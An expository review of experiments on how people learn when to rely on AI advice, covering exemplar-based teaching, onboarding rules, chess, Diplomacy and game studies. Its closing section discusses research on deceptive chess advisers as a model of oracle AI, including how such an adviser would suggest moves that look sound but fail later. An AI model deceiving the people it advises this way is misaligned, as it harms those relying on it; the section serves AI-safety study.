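An AI often makes its mistakes in particular kinds of cases. A chess program may handle pawn endings well but misjudge rook endings, and a player who knows this can judge when to rely on its suggestions without working out every line. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) proposed teaching people such patterns before they start work, using a few examples selected by an algorithm. The aim is to teach people when to defer to the AI, meaning to let its answer stand, and when to answer for themselves. This differs from the AlphaZero puzzles, where agreeing with the AI always counted as success.

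### Deferring by resemblance

To select good examples, the researchers needed a theory of what people do with them. Drawing on work in cognitive science, they assume that people decide by recalling similar cases. Someone with a new case compares it with the examples from training. If it is similar enough to one of them, they do what they learned to do there. If it resembles none of them, they fall back on whatever habit they had before training. In symbols:

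$$r(z) = \begin{cases} \text{vote}\,(B(z)) & \text{if } B(z) \neq \varnothing \\ g_0(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad B(z) = \{\, i : K(z, z_i) > \gamma_i \,\}$$

Here *r*(*z*) is 1 if the person defers to the AI on case *z* and 0 if they answer themselves. *K*(*z*, *z*ᵢ) is the similarity between the case and a remembered example *z*ᵢ, and *γ*ᵢ is how similar a case must be before that example applies. *B*(*z*) is the set of examples that apply. When they conflict, the person weights each by its similarity, so an example labelled "defer" with a similarity of 0.8 outweighs one labelled "answer yourself" with a similarity of 0.6. The old habit, *g*₀, might be to defer whenever the person's own chance of error exceeds some threshold.

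The label for each example depends on who has the lower expected loss:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (defer)} & \text{if } E[\text{person's loss}] \geq E[\text{AI's loss}] \\ 0 \text{ (answer yourself)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss can be as simple as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Because the label compares the person's loss with the AI's, "defer" can be correct even where the AI is usually wrong, if the person is wrong more often. Two people with different skills may need different labels for the same example. The model treats each person's skill as fixed, which suits experts better than beginners.

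### Choosing the examples

In an invented example, a player faces 100 chess positions of three kinds and defers to the program whenever their own chance of error is at least 40%.

| Kind of position | Positions | Player's mistakes alone | Program's mistakes | Player's habit | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kings and pawns only | 40 | 12 | 4 | Own move | Defer |
| Rook endings | 30 | 12 | 18 | Defer | Own move |
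| Attacks on the king | 30 | 18 | 3 | Defer | Defer |

With this habit, the player makes 12 + 18 + 3 = 33 mistakes. Adding one pawn ending to the teaching set prevents eight of them if the player applies its lesson to all pawn endings. Adding a rook ending prevents six. The program's advantage is largest in attacks on the king, but adding one of these prevents no mistakes because the player already defers in those positions. The algorithm would therefore choose a pawn ending first and a rook ending second, which leaves 19 mistakes.

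Real data rarely come sorted into groups, so the algorithm also has to find them. At each step, it tries every remaining example with every possible region around it. A region is the set of cases similar enough to the example for it to apply. The algorithm keeps the pair that reduces the total loss most, then repeats the search. Large regions cover more cases but are more likely to mix cases that need different actions. The researchers therefore require at least a share *α* of the cases in a region to have the same label as the example.

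Choosing the best next example each time may not produce the best set overall, but the researchers prove a limit on how much worse it can be:

$$L(D_m) \leq \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) L(D^*) + \frac{1}{e}\, L(\varnothing)$$

*L*(∅) is the loss from habit alone, *L*(*D*\*) is the loss after the best possible set of *m* examples, and *L*(*D*ₘ) is the loss after the algorithm's set. Since 1/*e* is about 0.37, the algorithm achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction in loss. In the chess illustration, this guarantees at most 24 mistakes after two examples, and the algorithm's choice leaves 19.

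The guarantee requires *α* = 1, so that every case in a region has the same label. It also assumes that the person applies each lesson to exactly the region shown. Overlapping examples then never conflict, and a new example changes only the cases that no earlier one covers. An example therefore reduces the loss less when added to a larger set, a property called submodularity, which the proof uses. Adding the *m* best examples would close the gap between the current loss and the lowest achievable one, so one of them must close at least 1/*m* of it, and the algorithm's next choice does at least as well. After *m* choices, at most (1 − 1/*m*)ᵐ of the initial gap remains, which is never more than 1/*e*.

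The theorem covers only the cases from which the algorithm chose its examples, and real people won't learn the regions exactly. Mozannar and colleagues used simulations to see how much such failures matter. A simulated person who deferred too often was 16.7 percentage points less accurate than someone who always made the better choice. Thirty examples, chosen with full knowledge of the person, reduced that gap to 6.4 points. The gap was 9.7 points if the person generalised each lesson somewhat too far or not far enough, and 13.5 points if the algorithm did not know where the person tended to go wrong.

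Selecting the examples may also matter less than the theory suggests. In a simulation with photographs, eight selected examples raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.4%, while eight random ones raised it to 95.3%.

### Four steps for each example

The person first works through the example as they would in real use, and can defer to the AI. They then see the correct answer, the AI's answer and the recommended action.

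Next, they see two examples from the edge of the region, one just inside and one just outside, which need opposite actions. For the pawn-ending lesson, these might be an unusual pawn ending and a position with similar pawns but a rook on each side. A list of the region's typical features also helps show how far the lesson applies. Finally, the person writes the lesson in their own words, such as "use the program's move when only kings and pawns are left".

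### The test with 150 crowdworkers

The researchers tested the method on questions that require facts from two passages of Wikipedia. The questions covered 11 topics, including plants, films and soccer. The researchers deleted a relevant sentence from each pair of passages to make the questions harder and give people a reason to use the AI. They had considered using a real question-answering model, but it had only a few small areas of weakness. Instead, they simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others, which made its faults easier to learn than those of most real systems.

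They recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 50 at random to each of three groups:

- The first group studied nine selected examples, each from a different topic, using the four steps.
- The second studied examples chosen by LIME, an established method for explaining a model's outputs, and saw no contrasting examples.
- The third had no teaching.

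Everyone then answered 15 questions without feedback. The AI was right on seven and wrong on eight. People could answer themselves or press a button to let the AI answer. Only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before pressing the button. The lessons that the two taught groups had written stayed on the screen.

The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one:

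| | Selected examples | LIME examples | Untaught, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions they left to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |

The overall scores of 58.2 and 57.6 are weak evidence of how much the teaching helped, because the two groups differed both in whether they were taught and in whether they saw the AI's answer. The teaching may have made up for not seeing the answer, or neither the teaching nor the answer may have mattered much. A fourth group with no teaching and no view of the answer would have helped to separate these possibilities.

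People who studied the selected examples did seem to know better when to answer for themselves. They scored ten points more than the untaught group on the questions they kept. Part of that difference may come from how people used the button. Mozannar and colleagues point out that someone who found the answer and saw that the AI agreed could press the button to save effort. This would lower the untaught group's score on the questions it kept and raise its score on those it left to the AI, because easy questions would move from the first set to the second. The LIME group is a better comparison because, like the group that studied the selected examples, it could not see the AI's answer. It scored 11 points less than that group on the questions it kept.

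People did not show the same improvement in knowing when to defer. The published averages imply that those who studied the selected examples left about 60% of questions to the AI when it was right and 51% when it was wrong, which gives a *d′* of about 0.23. The untaught group left about 61% and 39%, a *d′* of about 0.56, but they could judge the AI's actual answer, while the taught group had to remember which topics the AI was bad at.

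Some of the taught group's bad deferrals probably did no harm, because a person who has no idea of the answer loses nothing by leaving the question to the AI, even on a topic where they know it is weak. People have good reason to answer the question themselves when they have found the answer in the passage.

Only 25 of the 50 people who studied the selected examples wrote accurate lessons, such as "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants." Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. The 25 with accurate lessons scored 62.8 on the test, and the other 25 scored 53.5. Of the 50 people who studied the LIME examples, 14 wrote accurate lessons.

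That difference does not establish that learning the right lesson raised anyone's score, because the researchers sorted people into the two halves afterwards, by what they had written. Careful readers would be more likely both to spot the pattern and to answer reading questions correctly. The untaught group must also have included careful and careless readers, and its average of 57.6 lies between the averages of the two halves. If both halves had started out equal to the untaught group, the teaching would have raised scores by five points among those who understood it and lowered them by four among the rest. It is more likely that the two halves already differed before the teaching.

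People who wrote accurate lessons did not always make good choices about when to rely on the AI, which was right on only about 53% of the questions they left to it.

### Rules written by a language model

Half the participants had failed to find the pattern, so a natural next step was to tell them what it was. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues had a language model write the rules. They first recorded how people answered with and without the AI, so they could measure habits instead of assuming them. An algorithm then looked for regions where those habits hurt performance most, and the language model described each region from examples inside and outside it.

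The first description was often too loose. For one group of road photographs, it mentioned highways at night but not that the roads were empty. The algorithm searched for the image outside the region that best fitted the description and the image inside the region that fitted it worst, then prompted for a revision. After two rounds, the description specified an "uncongested highway during the night".

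In training, which the researchers call onboarding, people answered an example from each region and got feedback. They then saw the rule, how accurate people and the AI were in that region, and more examples. At the end, they repeated the examples they had got wrong. The researchers tested onboarding on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. The first task was to decide whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. The second was to answer multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older language model. During the test, some groups also saw on-screen recommendations to use or ignore the AI.

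| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on the traffic light task by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. People and the AI were about equally accurate alone, so following more advice indiscriminately would have left accuracy near 79%. The gain suggests that people became better at choosing when to follow the AI, though practice with feedback may also have made them better at finding traffic lights.

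It is less clear that the written rules produced the gain. Another group practised with feedback on examples from a different region-finding method, without any rules, and reached 80.4%. That was not significantly better than no onboarding, but it was too close to 82.6% to establish that the rules were better.

Onboarding made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI was so much better than the participants that knowing its weaknesses helped little, and because its explanations often included statements of uncertainty, which already warned people to be careful. Recommendations without onboarding seem to have lowered accuracy by about five points and slowed decisions by six seconds, though the drop in accuracy was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

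Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the exam-question training had failed. They first checked whether the AI's mistakes formed patterns worth teaching. A useful pattern has to cover a good share of the mistakes, and the AI has to fail often within it. They looked for topics on which a model was wrong on at least one in three attempts. In a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, covering 11.2%. If this trend continues, lessons about weak topics will cover a shrinking share of models' errors.

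GPT-3.5's mistakes did follow patterns, but the 2023 method described them poorly. On the maths exam questions, its descriptions scored 2.4 out of 5 for how well they matched the known weak subjects. Descriptions from a simpler method, which gave another language model all the mistakes and asked what they had in common, scored about 4.5.

Stringham and colleagues then ran a new test using the 2023 study's questions and rules. They asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, whether they would use the AI on each of 20 questions, then asked about the same questions again after the lessons. Eighteen participants became better at predicting when the AI would fail. The study had no untaught group, and participants who knew the researchers may have guessed what result they hoped for.

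Accuracy also fell sharply on some topics, which the average does not show. It rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. People seem to have applied some rules to questions where those rules did not fit.

How well people predict an AI's failures is worth measuring separately from the final score. But this skill will not always lead to better decisions, because someone who gets about half of the exam questions right gains little from rejecting an AI that is also right half the time.

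### Practice without selected examples

People might learn how good an AI is just by seeing many of its answers. Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022), in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, included such practice in a judge–adviser experiment. Participants predicted a school pupil's final grade from facts such as absences and the parents' jobs. In each of 30 training rounds, they made a prediction and then saw the correct grade and the AI's prediction. The 30 test rounds followed the usual judge–adviser steps. The response shift is the distance between a person's first and final answers.

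The 167 participants were split into 12 groups, which differed in the quality of the AI and in the explanations they saw. Some groups had a good AI, with a typical error of 2.9 grade points, and others had a poor one, with a typical error of 4.1. People moved their answers further after seeing the good AI's predictions than after seeing the poor one's. With the good AI, their revised answers were significantly more accurate than their first ones. With the poor AI, the improvement was not significant.

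This fits the idea that people had learned during training which kind of AI they had, but every group was trained, so the experiment cannot show what the training contributed. People may instead have noticed during the test that some predictions looked implausible. Their errors on the task stayed level through all 30 training rounds, even though they received a kind of feedback that regular chatbot users seldom get.

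The response shift can also be misleading as a measure of trust. Shafti and colleagues found that people with larger initial errors shifted more (a correlation of 0.31) and took this to mean that weaker performers relied more on the AI. But a person whose first answer is far off will usually be further from a good AI's prediction, so they will shift more even if they give the prediction the same weight as everyone else. Weight of advice avoids this problem.

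### General lessons about AI

Most people who use language models will never get lessons about one specific system's mistakes. An easier approach is to teach them about their own judgement, or about AI in general, and hope that they become more careful.

A tutorial tested by He and colleagues (2023) helped people judge their own performance on logic questions. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the results of the 249 participants. Among people who had misjudged their own performance, the tutorial reduced the error in their estimates by about a third. However, on questions where the AI's advice was wrong, the tutorial's estimated effect on accuracy was −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to +6.0), so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

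Making people warier of AI may have just as little effect on their decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were warned in advance about AI as a source of information. Their general trust in AI fell, but the AI's false statements influenced their reasoning as much as before.

People's reports of what they have learned are also no substitute for a test. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who played the part of a language model in training rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in a control group. It is doubtful that such ratings carry over to behaviour. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.01 between pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI and their scores on science problems solved with a chatbot.

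That study mainly tested a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and fail, and practised improving questions and checking answers. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot, as did pupils who had not attended. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

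Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete questions, compared with 67% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3).

These differences may not all be due to the workshop. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, and the researchers didn't measure how good the pupils already were at science. They also excluded 46 of the original 162 pupils, including 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test. For telling complete questions from incomplete ones, Clerc and colleagues calculated a *d′* of 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, not a significant difference.

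They also cite a school study by Puppart and Aru (2025), in which a short AI-literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. The two results are compatible because a pupil can learn to ask for a fuller answer and still believe a wrong one.

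## Experiments with advice given during a game

Most people start using an AI without being taught its weaknesses, and they learn to judge it from how its suggestions turn out. Several experiments have recreated this situation by giving players advice during a game or a series of puzzles and recording when they followed it.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

People might accept a suggestion because they trust the adviser or because they doubt themselves. Chong, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these reasons in an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University with 100 people who knew the rules of chess (*Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, 2022). *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence during an artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure.

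Participants worked through three practice puzzles and 30 test puzzles, all from positions with a forced checkmate in four moves. In each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made their final choice. The screen then showed whether the final move was advantageous or disadvantageous. After every puzzle, they rated their own ability to make good chess moves and the AI's.

A good suggestion was the chess engine's first choice, and a bad one was its seventh choice, which always left the player worse off than the opponent. For half of the participants, 80% of the suggestions were good in the first 20 puzzles and 20% in the last ten. The percentages were reversed for the other half. An advantageous move earned five points and a disadvantageous one lost five. Players won extra money if they scored above 40, which took at least 20 advantageous moves. Copying the AI every time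 would have produced about 18 in the first group and 12 in the second.

Chong and colleagues found that participants' confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI, predicted whether they accepted a suggestion. They also describe a vicious cycle. A player accepts a bad suggestion, learns that the move was bad and blames their own poor play. This lowers their confidence in themselves and makes them more likely to accept the next suggestion, even though the AI caused the mistake.

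The feedback may have encouraged this because it covered only the final move. Players who rejected a suggestion never learned whether it would have been better, and those who accepted one got a single assessment of a move that the AI had suggested and they had chosen.

The researchers controlled the AI's accuracy but not the players' confidence, so the link between confidence and accepting advice could partly reflect skill. Weak players have good reason to rate themselves low and to take more advice. If that explains much of the link, making players more confident would not improve their decisions.

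### A revealed move or an alert

Even advice that is always good can have drawbacks. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues report an experiment on this in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* About 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games under three conditions. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked such moments as important. In the rest, players had no help.

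Players who saw the best move usually played better at that moment than players who got only an alert. But on the following moves, without help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who got an alert thought for longer after it and also played better on later moves. Both kinds of help were better than none. For expert players, alerts brought over 70% of the benefit of revealed moves, while weaker players benefited less from them.

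Poulidis and colleagues call the later decline the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to reduced effort. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Another possible explanation is that the best move led to positions that were harder to play, whereas players who had found their own move would more often be in a position they understood. Researchers could separate the two explanations by starting both groups from the same position after the help and comparing their next moves.

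The alerts were also unusually informative, because a player who knows that a move is critical also knows there is something to find. A less accurate system would sometimes lead players to look for something that isn't there. A separate 12-week experiment with chess clubs examined whether the loss of effort builds up over time.

### Good moves that need a good follow-up

In the position with the pawn on c7, promoting to a rook wins only if White also finds the next move. The new rook threatens checkmate on the a-file, and Black's best defence is to put a rook on a4. White must then move the king to b3, where it attacks that rook and creates a second threat of checkmate. A player who accepts the program's suggestion but misses the king move is left with a rook against a rook, normally a draw, and does no better than by promoting to a queen.

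In other positions, missing the follow-up loses the game. Suppose a club player must choose between two moves. The engine's top-ranked move wins by force if the player then finds three exact moves in a row, but any mistake loses. A quieter move leads to a level position that people find easy to play. In the invented numbers below, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| Who plays the rest of the game | Expected score after the engine's move | Expected score after the quieter move |
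|---|---|---|
| A perfect player | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| An expert who finds each exact move 95% of the time | 0.95³ = 0.86 | 0.65 |
| A club player who finds each exact move 70% of the time | 0.70³ = 0.34 | 0.60 |

The engine's move is the best advice for the expert and bad advice for the club player. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* states the general rule in the notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected score after move *a* in position *s* if this particular person plays on, and *V*(*s*) the expected score if they also choose the current move themselves. The benefit of a suggestion is then

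$$\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

If the club player would score 0.55 without advice, the engine's move has a Δ of −0.21 and the quieter move a Δ of +0.05. An engine does not account for this difference because it calculates *Q* for a perfect player.

The club player's expected score after the engine's move is higher if the adviser keeps helping. It rises to 0.49 if the adviser supplies one of the three exact moves, and to 0.70 if it supplies two, which is better than the score for the quieter move. An engine's top-ranked move is therefore safer advice from an assistant that comments on every move than from one that advises only once.

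To estimate *Q* for real players, the researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games, along with the players' ratings. They then simulated games from 100,000 random positions at each of five rating levels. When the adviser made a single suggestion, simulated players rated 800 won over 2 percentage points more games if the move was chosen for their level than if it was the engine's choice. For players rated 2400, the difference was only about 0.3 points. When the adviser gave repeated advice, the engine's choices became better once the adviser was choosing about half of the moves for players rated 800, or about one move in twenty for players rated 2400.

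The difference was much larger in a test with 20 club players, because the researchers picked positions where they expected it to be large. Each participant played 30 fast games against a program that imitated human play. Below a rating of 2000, players won significantly more often after moves suited to their level than after the engine's moves. At the lowest level, the gap was more than 35 percentage points. Above 2000, there was no difference, although the simulations had predicted a gap of at least 20 points. Strong players seem to handle the engine's moves better than the model predicted.

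Participants could not reject the suggested moves, so the experiment tested the quality of the advice, not reliance on it. It still affects how to interpret studies of reliance. If a researcher labels moves with an engine, the club player who chooses the quieter move counts as under-relying on advice, even though that move was the right choice for that player. The Carnegie Mellon puzzles avoided this problem by stopping after one move, so players could earn points for starting a checkmate they could never have finished.

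### Novices and veterans in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. They negotiate in private, write down their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. Cicero is a program from Meta that plays the game at a very high level. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned it into an adviser called Pholus. Pholus suggested moves and messages to send to other players, taking into account what the player it was advising had already written and planned.

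Forty-one people played 12 games, for a total of 1,070 player turns. Some players were veterans, and others had never played before. On each turn, the researchers randomly gave each player move advice, message advice, both or neither.

| | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

The veterans rejected nearly all of the advice, although copies of Cicero played in the same 12 games and won eight. This looks like under-reliance, but it is hard to confirm because Diplomacy has no engine that can label each suggestion right or wrong. Gu and colleagues also report that Pholus sometimes recommended attacking a country the player wanted as an ally, so a veteran with a long-term plan could have had good reason to refuse.

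Acceptance rates also understate the advice's influence, because players often rewrote a suggested message in their own words, which did not count as accepting it. Novices' planned moves already matched 80% of Pholus's suggestions at the start of a turn. By the end, the match had fallen by about 10%, so novices were not simply changing their plans to follow the program's recommendations.

The effect on results was small. In a regression, having no advice was associated with about 0.05 fewer points per turn. Players did best with both kinds of advice, while message advice alone was associated with slightly worse results. Because the type of advice changed every turn, a player without advice might still have been following a plan Pholus had suggested earlier, which would hide some of the benefit. In the five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player was knocked out,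 compared with a typical three or four per game, but five games are too few to say how much of the difference came from the advice.

### Reacting to each result

Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, tracked how much people relied on algorithmic advice in each round of rock–paper–scissors. Nobody can reliably beat an opponent who chooses at random, but people tend to follow patterns, such as repeating a choice that has just won. The researchers took a strong entry from a programming contest and used about 10,000 rounds against people to train it to exploit these patterns.

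In the main part of the experiment, 88 people played 50 rounds with the program's advice against human opponents who had none. In each round, the advised players chose an option, saw the recommendation, and then stayed or switched. Once they saw the opponent's choice, they knew how the other option would have turned out.

The advice was only slightly better than people's own choices. Following all of it raised the chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and lowered the chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. With two points for a win and one for a draw, this would raise the score over 50 rounds from about 47.8 to 52.3 points. Participants averaged 50.1, roughly half of the possible gain. They rejected 50.2% of the recommendations that contradicted their first choice. They would have scored about the same by tossing a coin whenever the program disagreed with them, so there is little sign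 that they could tell which recommendations to take.

People's next decision depended on their last decision and its result. The table shows how often they rejected a recommendation after each outcome, counting only advice that contradicted their first choice.

| Result of the previous round | After accepting advice | After rejecting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 15.5% | 79.0% |
| Draw | 27.5% | 79.4% |
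| Loss | 37.1% | 58.0% |

Some people reject more advice than others, which explains part of the gap between the columns. But Gill and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they compared decisions made by the same person. People treated a draw as worse than a win after accepting advice, but after rejecting it, they were as likely to keep rejecting advice following a draw as following a win. They seem to have judged the program more strictly than themselves.

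However, participants could learn very little about the program from a single round, because its advice won only 4.6 percentage points more often than it lost. By the usual formula, it would take about 1,200 rounds for an advantage that small to be two standard errors above zero. Participants had 50 rounds, so most of what they reacted to was luck.

Players rejected 43.9% of recommendations when their opponent was a copy of the program advising them, compared with 35.2% when they played against people. This may have been sensible, because an adviser exactly as good as the opponent provides no advantage.

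A few results also had a large influence in a study of hand-and-brain chess, in which one partner, the "brain", names a type of piece and the other, the "hand", decides where to move it. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) paired 21 club players with Maia, a program that imitates human play, including its mistakes. The participants chose their role on every turn. Their ratings ranged from 400 to 2200, and the researchers did not tell them that Maia was playing at 1500.

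The players switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves. Moves after a switch were worse, losing an average of 0.79 of a pawn, compared with 0.60 when players kept their role. Switching may not have caused this difference. Players may have switched when they were already unsure what to do, and the program made the final choice whenever the player was the brain.

The interviews tell us more about reliance. After an early move lost a knight, one player spent the rest of the game limiting the program's options. Another became convinced that the program was playing badly on purpose. One player tested it with an easy decision, to see whether it would move a piece that was under attack. Such a test is a better way to learn about a partner than waiting for a serious mistake, because the player knows the right answer in advance.

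### Blaming the wrong adviser

When the result comes only after many decisions, players also have to work out which piece of advice was responsible. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* tested this with 26 people who played a game as commanders of a small naval force. They had to divide five aircraft between protecting their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI recommended how many to send for defence, and another recommended how many to send for attack. Each of the six test games lasted up to seven minutes, with one decision a minute and a score at the end.

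The defence adviser tended to launch several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players generally scored higher when they waited and launched a few at a time. The timing of attacks affected scores less. Yet after a bad game, players often delayed their next attack and left their defence unchanged. Players who had attacked early in a bad game changed their timing significantly more often than those who had attacked late. The researchers conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser.

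That conclusion depends on what the players were thinking. Delaying an attack keeps aircraft in reserve, so some players may have seen it as a way to fix their defence. The experiment also can't show how much the delay in feedback contributed, because no group received feedback after each decision and everyone could see a running score during the game.

The final score was a poor guide to the advisers' quality. Participants had badly trained advisers in the easy games and well-trained ones in the medium and hard games. Scores were highest in the easy games, so anyone judging the advisers by score would have had reason to prefer the badly trained ones.

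### Good advice from a person

Players who reject a machine's good advice might also have rejected it from a person. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) studied how 102 tournament chess players in Lebanon responded to human advice. The players judged who was ahead in 20 positions, and by how much, from four possible answers. They then saw another person's answers and could change their own. For ten positions, the adviser was a master rated 2335, higher than any participant, who got 75% right. For the other ten, the adviser was a casual player who got 15% right, worse than random guessing. Half of the participants knew which adviser they had.

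The master's advice raised the share of correct answers by 9.6 percentage points for the stronger half of the players (from 41.2% to 50.8%) and for the weaker half (from 32.9% to 42.5%). If the players had followed the advice whenever it was more likely to be correct than their own answer, the stronger half would have gained 22 points and the weaker half 30.

Players kept their own answer about half the time even when they knew the master disagreed, and this hurt their accuracy. If the master's mistakes were independent of theirs, the master would have been right in about 70% of those disagreements and the players in only 12% to 16%. Players followed the master's answer exactly in 39% to 43% of cases, not much more than the 34% of correct AI advice that people adopted in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets.

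People therefore ignore good advice from other people too, so a low acceptance rate alone does not establish algorithm aversion. But Bouacida and colleagues' experiment had no machine adviser, so it cannot show whether the same players would have listened more or less to an engine.

### Skill, feedback and delay

Skilled players sometimes accept more advice than weaker ones. In the Lebanon experiment, when players did not know who the adviser was, the stronger ones kept their own answers in 80% of disagreements, compared with 64% for the weaker ones. When they knew the adviser was the master, the stronger players followed the advice slightly more often than the weaker players did. In rock–paper–scissors, people who thought they were good at strategy games also accepted more of the program's advice. Skill seems to make people less willing to take advice from an unknown source, which is often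 reasonable. In the Lebanon experiment, an adviser picked at random from the two would be right 45% of the time, barely more often than the stronger players were on their own.

Most of these experiments gave frequent feedback, but it seldom told players whether the advice had been good.

| Study | Quality of the advice | What players learned afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chong and colleagues | 80% or 20% good, with a change after puzzle 20 | Whether their final move was good |
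| Poulidis and colleagues | Highly accurate | How the game went |
| Gu and colleagues | Strong, but sometimes against the player's plans | What everyone did that turn |
| Gill and colleagues | Slightly better than the player | The result of both options |
| Nargund and colleagues | Average club level | How the game went |
| Parakh and Feigh | Well trained or badly trained | A running score and a final score |
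| Bouacida and colleagues | 75% or 15% right | Only the adviser's answers |

Gill and colleagues' participants had the most complete feedback, but luck made it nearly useless. Players would learn most clearly from a task where luck plays little part and they see the value of both their own move and the suggested one. None of these studies varied the feedback or the delay while keeping everything else the same, so differences between them are only suggestive.

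Games also leave out much of what matters when people use advice at work. The stakes here were small, such as $10 for a correct answer in Lebanon, and no third party suffered from a mistake. Nobody had to justify their choice to a manager or a patient. None of the advisers tried to deceive the player, although advisers do in some other chess trials. Players may also want to win with their own ideas, since that is much of the pleasure of a game. Someone processing insurance claims has less reason to mind relying on a machine's ideas, so experiments with games could make people look more reluctant to accept advice than they would be in an office.

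## Chess trials with advisers who may be lying

The advisers in the previous experiments made mistakes, but none was trying to make the player lose. A dishonest adviser can give good advice for most of a game and save bad advice for the moment when it does the most damage. The work on this problem in chess consists of a theoretical proposal and a few informal trials. The trials are case reports, so we can't use them to estimate how often people are fooled.

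### A friendly adviser or a deceptive one

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes training two kinds of chess adviser, one to help the player win and one to make the player lose. The advisers would provide practice for dealing with an "oracle", a very powerful AI that can affect the world only by exchanging messages with people. Chess programs are already far stronger than any human, so a chess adviser could be a small, harmless model of an oracle.

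In this design, the player gets a single adviser for the whole game, randomly assigned to be honest or lying. Both kinds are much stronger at chess than the player and the opponent. The player knows the odds of getting each kind, and the odds are bad enough that ignoring all the advice works better than following all of it. The advice helps only players who can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

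An AI would play all the roles at first, because training takes millions of games, and people could take over as the player later. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, then either keep it or switch to a suggested move, as in a judge–adviser experiment. The main result would be the minimum chance of a friendly adviser at which listening helps the player. Miller and colleagues would consider it a worse result if the player ignored all advice below a 40% chance than if the player did so only below 20%.

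A player who will almost certainly lose without advice has reason to follow even an adviser who is probably deceptive. The researchers can't assess the player's judgement from such cases, so they would keep track of how likely the player thinks a win is.

### Moves that look good to a person

A player will soon ignore a deceptive adviser that suggests obviously bad moves. The adviser has to suggest moves that look good to that player but fail several moves later. An ordinary engine can calculate that a move fails, but whether the move looks good depends on how people think about chess.

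Some of the technology a deceptive chess adviser would need already exists. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, the program that partnered club players in the hand-and-brain experiment. The researchers wanted to predict which move a player at a given level would make and when that player would make a serious mistake. Weakened versions of an ordinary engine did not do this well. A deceptive adviser could use such predictions to steer the game towards positions where the player is likely to go wrong.

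Friendly advisers also have to consider how a move looks to the player. In the position with the pawn on c7, advice to promote to a rook looks like sabotage. The adviser can defend it by showing the stalemate, but few strong moves have such a short proof, and a deceptive adviser can copy any reassurance a friendly one gives. A friendly adviser might do better to suggest a slightly weaker move that the player can understand.

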